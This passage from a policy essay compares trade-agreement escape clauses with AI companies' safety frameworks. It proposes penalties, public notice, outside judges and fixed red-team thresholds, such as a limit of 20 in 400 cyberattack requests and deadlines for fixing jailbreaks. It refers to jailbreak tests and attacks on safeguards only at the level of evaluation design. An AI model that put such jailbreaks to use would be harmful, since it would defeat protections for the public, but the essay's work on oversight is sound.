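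*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) considers the harder case in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. AI companies also know more than outsiders about how badly they need an exception. A price helps because a company that pays 5 for an exception shows that the exception is worth at least 5 to it, so outsiders don't have to take its word.

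Trade history suggests that governments use an escape clause less when doing so carries a penalty. Under GATT, the main world trade agreement before 1995, a government that used the official escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which are meant for unfairly priced imports and carried no such penalty, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The two measures have different legal grounds, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. But negotiators thought it mattered, and they later banned another way of avoiding it and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years in which a country used the escape clause.

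Placing conditions on one way out of a commitment achieves little if a company can use another way out without meeting them. OpenAI's competitor clause has this weakness, because the company can also take rivals' models into account when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### What an AI company could pay

Companies already risk their reputations when they break safety commitments. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. But nobody can tell in advance how bad the damage will be, and a company may hope that few people notice.

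A fixed payment is more predictable. For example, a company could put money into an account held by an independent body and forfeit the money if it departed from a rule. The sum would have to be large, because $10 million is less than two hours' revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a week.

Delay may be a better penalty than money. A company could promise to postpone its next general release by four weeks each time it left a safety rule. The delay would hurt more when the release was more valuable, so the penalty would tend to grow with the temptation to leave the rule. The delayed release should be an ordinary product, because delaying the emergency measure itself would defeat the purpose of the exception. There is some evidence that delays do hurt companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI described its own pause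 in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage.

The comparison with trade fails in several ways, most seriously because a price selects the cases in which leaving is worth most to the company. In the worked example these were the real emergencies, but they may not be in practice. Beating a rival to market might be worth 30 to a company, while helping hospitals fend off an attack might be worth only 8. Any price high enough to prevent the first would also prevent the second. In trade, the escape clause is meant to relieve political pressure on the government that uses it, so that government's valuation is a sensible guide. A safety exception is supposed to serve the public, and the company's valuation may be a poor guide to how much the public would benefit.

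Trade agreements also have other parties who suffer when a country raises its barriers. They notice, can sometimes retaliate, and tolerate the exception because they may need one later. People put at risk by an AI model may not know about an exception, and they have no comparable way to retaliate. Agreements among developers could add some parties who would notice and could respond. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, though it left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass.

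Finally, nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights the way a government can remove a temporary tariff. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control agreements have often had no temporary escape clauses, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They attribute this to steadier domestic politics in that field. Irreversible harm may be another reason, and it suggests that companies should allow few exceptions, if any, for their most dangerous models.

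### Conditions for flexibility that can fail

A penalty is therefore not enough. A company that wants to keep some discretion and still be open to refutation must also meet the six conditions below. Each rules out a way of explaining away a failure afterward, but each also has a drawback.

| Condition | What a company could do without it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| State in advance what triggers an exception | Discover after the event that the situation was exceptional | The list will miss some real emergencies |
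| Give public notice | Leave the rule and tell nobody | Attackers and rivals may learn where the company is weak |
| Set an expiry date | Turn a temporary exception into the normal rule | The exception may end while the emergency continues |
| Make no change while a threshold is in play | Rewrite the rule to fit the model | A bad rule stays in force when it matters most |
| Appoint an outside judge | Decide its own case | Time, money and access to secrets |
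| Name a result that would count as failure | Accept every result as good enough | Staff may work toward the test, and a sound safeguard may fail by bad luck |

The condition on changes needs a definition of when a threshold is in play. This period could run from the day a company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold until 30 days after the model's release. For Astra, it would have begun on 6 August. OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework during this period but judged Astra under the existing thresholds, so it seems to have met the condition, though it had not promised to.

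Two exceptions would make this condition less burdensome. The company could strengthen a requirement at once, and it could apply a looser version to later models. Without the second exception, a company that always had some model near a threshold could never loosen its rules. If a change tightened some parts of a requirement and loosened others, the outside judge would have to decide whether it was stricter or looser overall.

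Only the exception should expire, not the whole framework, and the company should publish a new explanation each time it renews the exception. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating an entire trade agreement is much more burdensome than using an escape clause within it. A company that had to rewrite its whole framework each year would also have many chances to loosen good rules.

The outside judge doesn't need the power to forbid anything. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, an international institution mainly verifies whether a country has borne the penalty, and the other members draw their own conclusions. A judge of AI companies could similarly confirm whether an exception met the stated conditions and whether the company bore the penalty.

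OpenAI's September guidelines contain a weaker version of this check. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that someone who did not help prepare a safety case must write a dissenting report, and that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. The dissenting report could expose a bad argument, but its writer and the senior leaders all work for the company, so outsiders would still depend on its account of what they decided. The guidelines also provide for auditors with enough access to verify the evidence, who could serve as the outside judge if they were independent and free to publish.

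### One clause, rewritten

OpenAI's central sufficiency clause requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The table below rewrites this clause and the surrounding provisions for one danger, criminals using a model for cyberattacks. All figures are illustrative.

| What OpenAI's framework provides | Rewritten line | What became checkable |
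|---|---|---|
| Staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, with no duty to publish it | "We will publish every efficacy threshold at least 30 days before the final test." | The date, and whether the company moved a threshold afterward |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | "Our safeguards are insufficient if more than 20 of 400 new requests obtain usable help with a cyberattack." | Whether the count was above 20 |
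| The Safety Advisory Group finds that "it is confident" in the safeguards | "Outside testers will write the requests, score the answers by a guide fixed in advance, and publish the count." | Whether the company's confidence agrees with the outside result |
| Leadership can accept the remaining risk | "We may release a model that fails only to vetted defenders, and only if the testers confirm that a major attack is under way. We will announce this within 24 hours and end access after 60 days unless the testers confirm that the attack continues." | The reason, the users, the announcement and the end date |
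| Nothing further happens if leadership accepts the risk | "Each exception will delay our next general release by four weeks." | Whether the company paid the price |
| If safeguards seem not to work, the company reviews them | "If we have not blocked a serious jailbreak within 72 hours of the testers confirming it, we will suspend the affected access." | Both times, and whether access stopped |
| The framework is a "living document" | "We will not loosen these lines for a model while its threshold is in play." | The dates and wording of successive versions |

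Several of these lines build on measures that OpenAI already lists as examples, such as the time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. The rewrite mainly adds figures, dates and consequences.

The test of 400 requests would separate good safeguards from poor ones fairly well. If each request succeeds or fails independently, safeguards with a true rate of 3 percent of such requests let through would fail the test about 1 time in 100, and safeguards with a true rate of 8.5 percent would pass less than 1 time in 100. At a true rate of 5 percent, safeguards would be about equally likely to pass or fail, so the company would be wise to aim well below the limit.

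Astra let through 8.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's published jailbreak tests, but it might still have passed the rewritten clause. The published figure measures the model's refusals, while OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitoring. The outside testers would have to test the complete system, with prompts the company had not seen.

The clause still requires some judgment. Testers have to decide what counts as "usable help", and nobody can prove that a rate of 5 percent keeps the risk of catastrophe low. A company could also prepare so narrowly for the test that it neglected other dangers. OpenAI should therefore keep the original wording alongside the new test. A model would have to pass the test, and the Safety Advisory Group would still have to find that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Leaders could not argue away a failed test, and the group would still have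 to consider dangers that the test missed.

If the testers counted 34 and OpenAI still released the model to everyone, that would be a breach. If they counted 10 but other researchers later showed with similar requests that the real rate was 20 percent, the company's finding would have been false. If criminals caused severe harm even though the real rate was below the limit, that would be evidence that the policy had failed, and the company could no longer explain that away by redefining "sufficient".

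### Would companies promise only what is easy?

A company that has to be precise may choose a target it has already met. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework provides some evidence for this worry. Williams and Freund call the commitments that Anthropic makes regardless of what its rivals do "relatively modest", and give the example of maintaining its ASL-3 protections, which were already in place.

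But they could call the commitment modest because it was clear enough to compare with what Anthropic was already doing. A vague promise of strong protection might have required just as little, but readers would have found that harder to see. Customers and legislators can tell that a company with a limit of 20 successful requests in 400 has promised more than one with a limit of 80, but they can't compare two companies that both promise "robust" safeguards.

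Allowing a company to leave a rule in an emergency, subject to a penalty, can also make it willing to promise more. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses. Suppose a strict safety rule would bring a company 2 units of trust a year, but each year there is a 10 percent chance of an emergency in which obeying the rule would lose it the equivalent of 30 units. The expected loss is 3 units a year, which is more than the company gains, so it would refuse the rule. If it could leave the rule in an emergency for a penalty of 5 units, the expected loss would fall to 0.5, and it would benefit from adopting the rule.

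This argument fails if nobody rewards a difficult promise. In the example, a company that gained only 0.3 units of trust from the strict rule would still refuse it. Publishing grades under the grading rubric is meant to encourage companies to compete on safety. The grades would do more good if they gave credit for what a framework rules out and for how far this goes beyond the company's existing practice.

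A company can also commit in advance to stricter limits, while they are distant enough to seem manageable. For instance, it could promise to lower the limit of 20 successful requests to 12 after a year and to 6 after two. If it then found the lower limits impossible to meet, it would have to give notice and raise them before any model was being judged against a threshold, so outsiders could see exactly how much it had loosened them.
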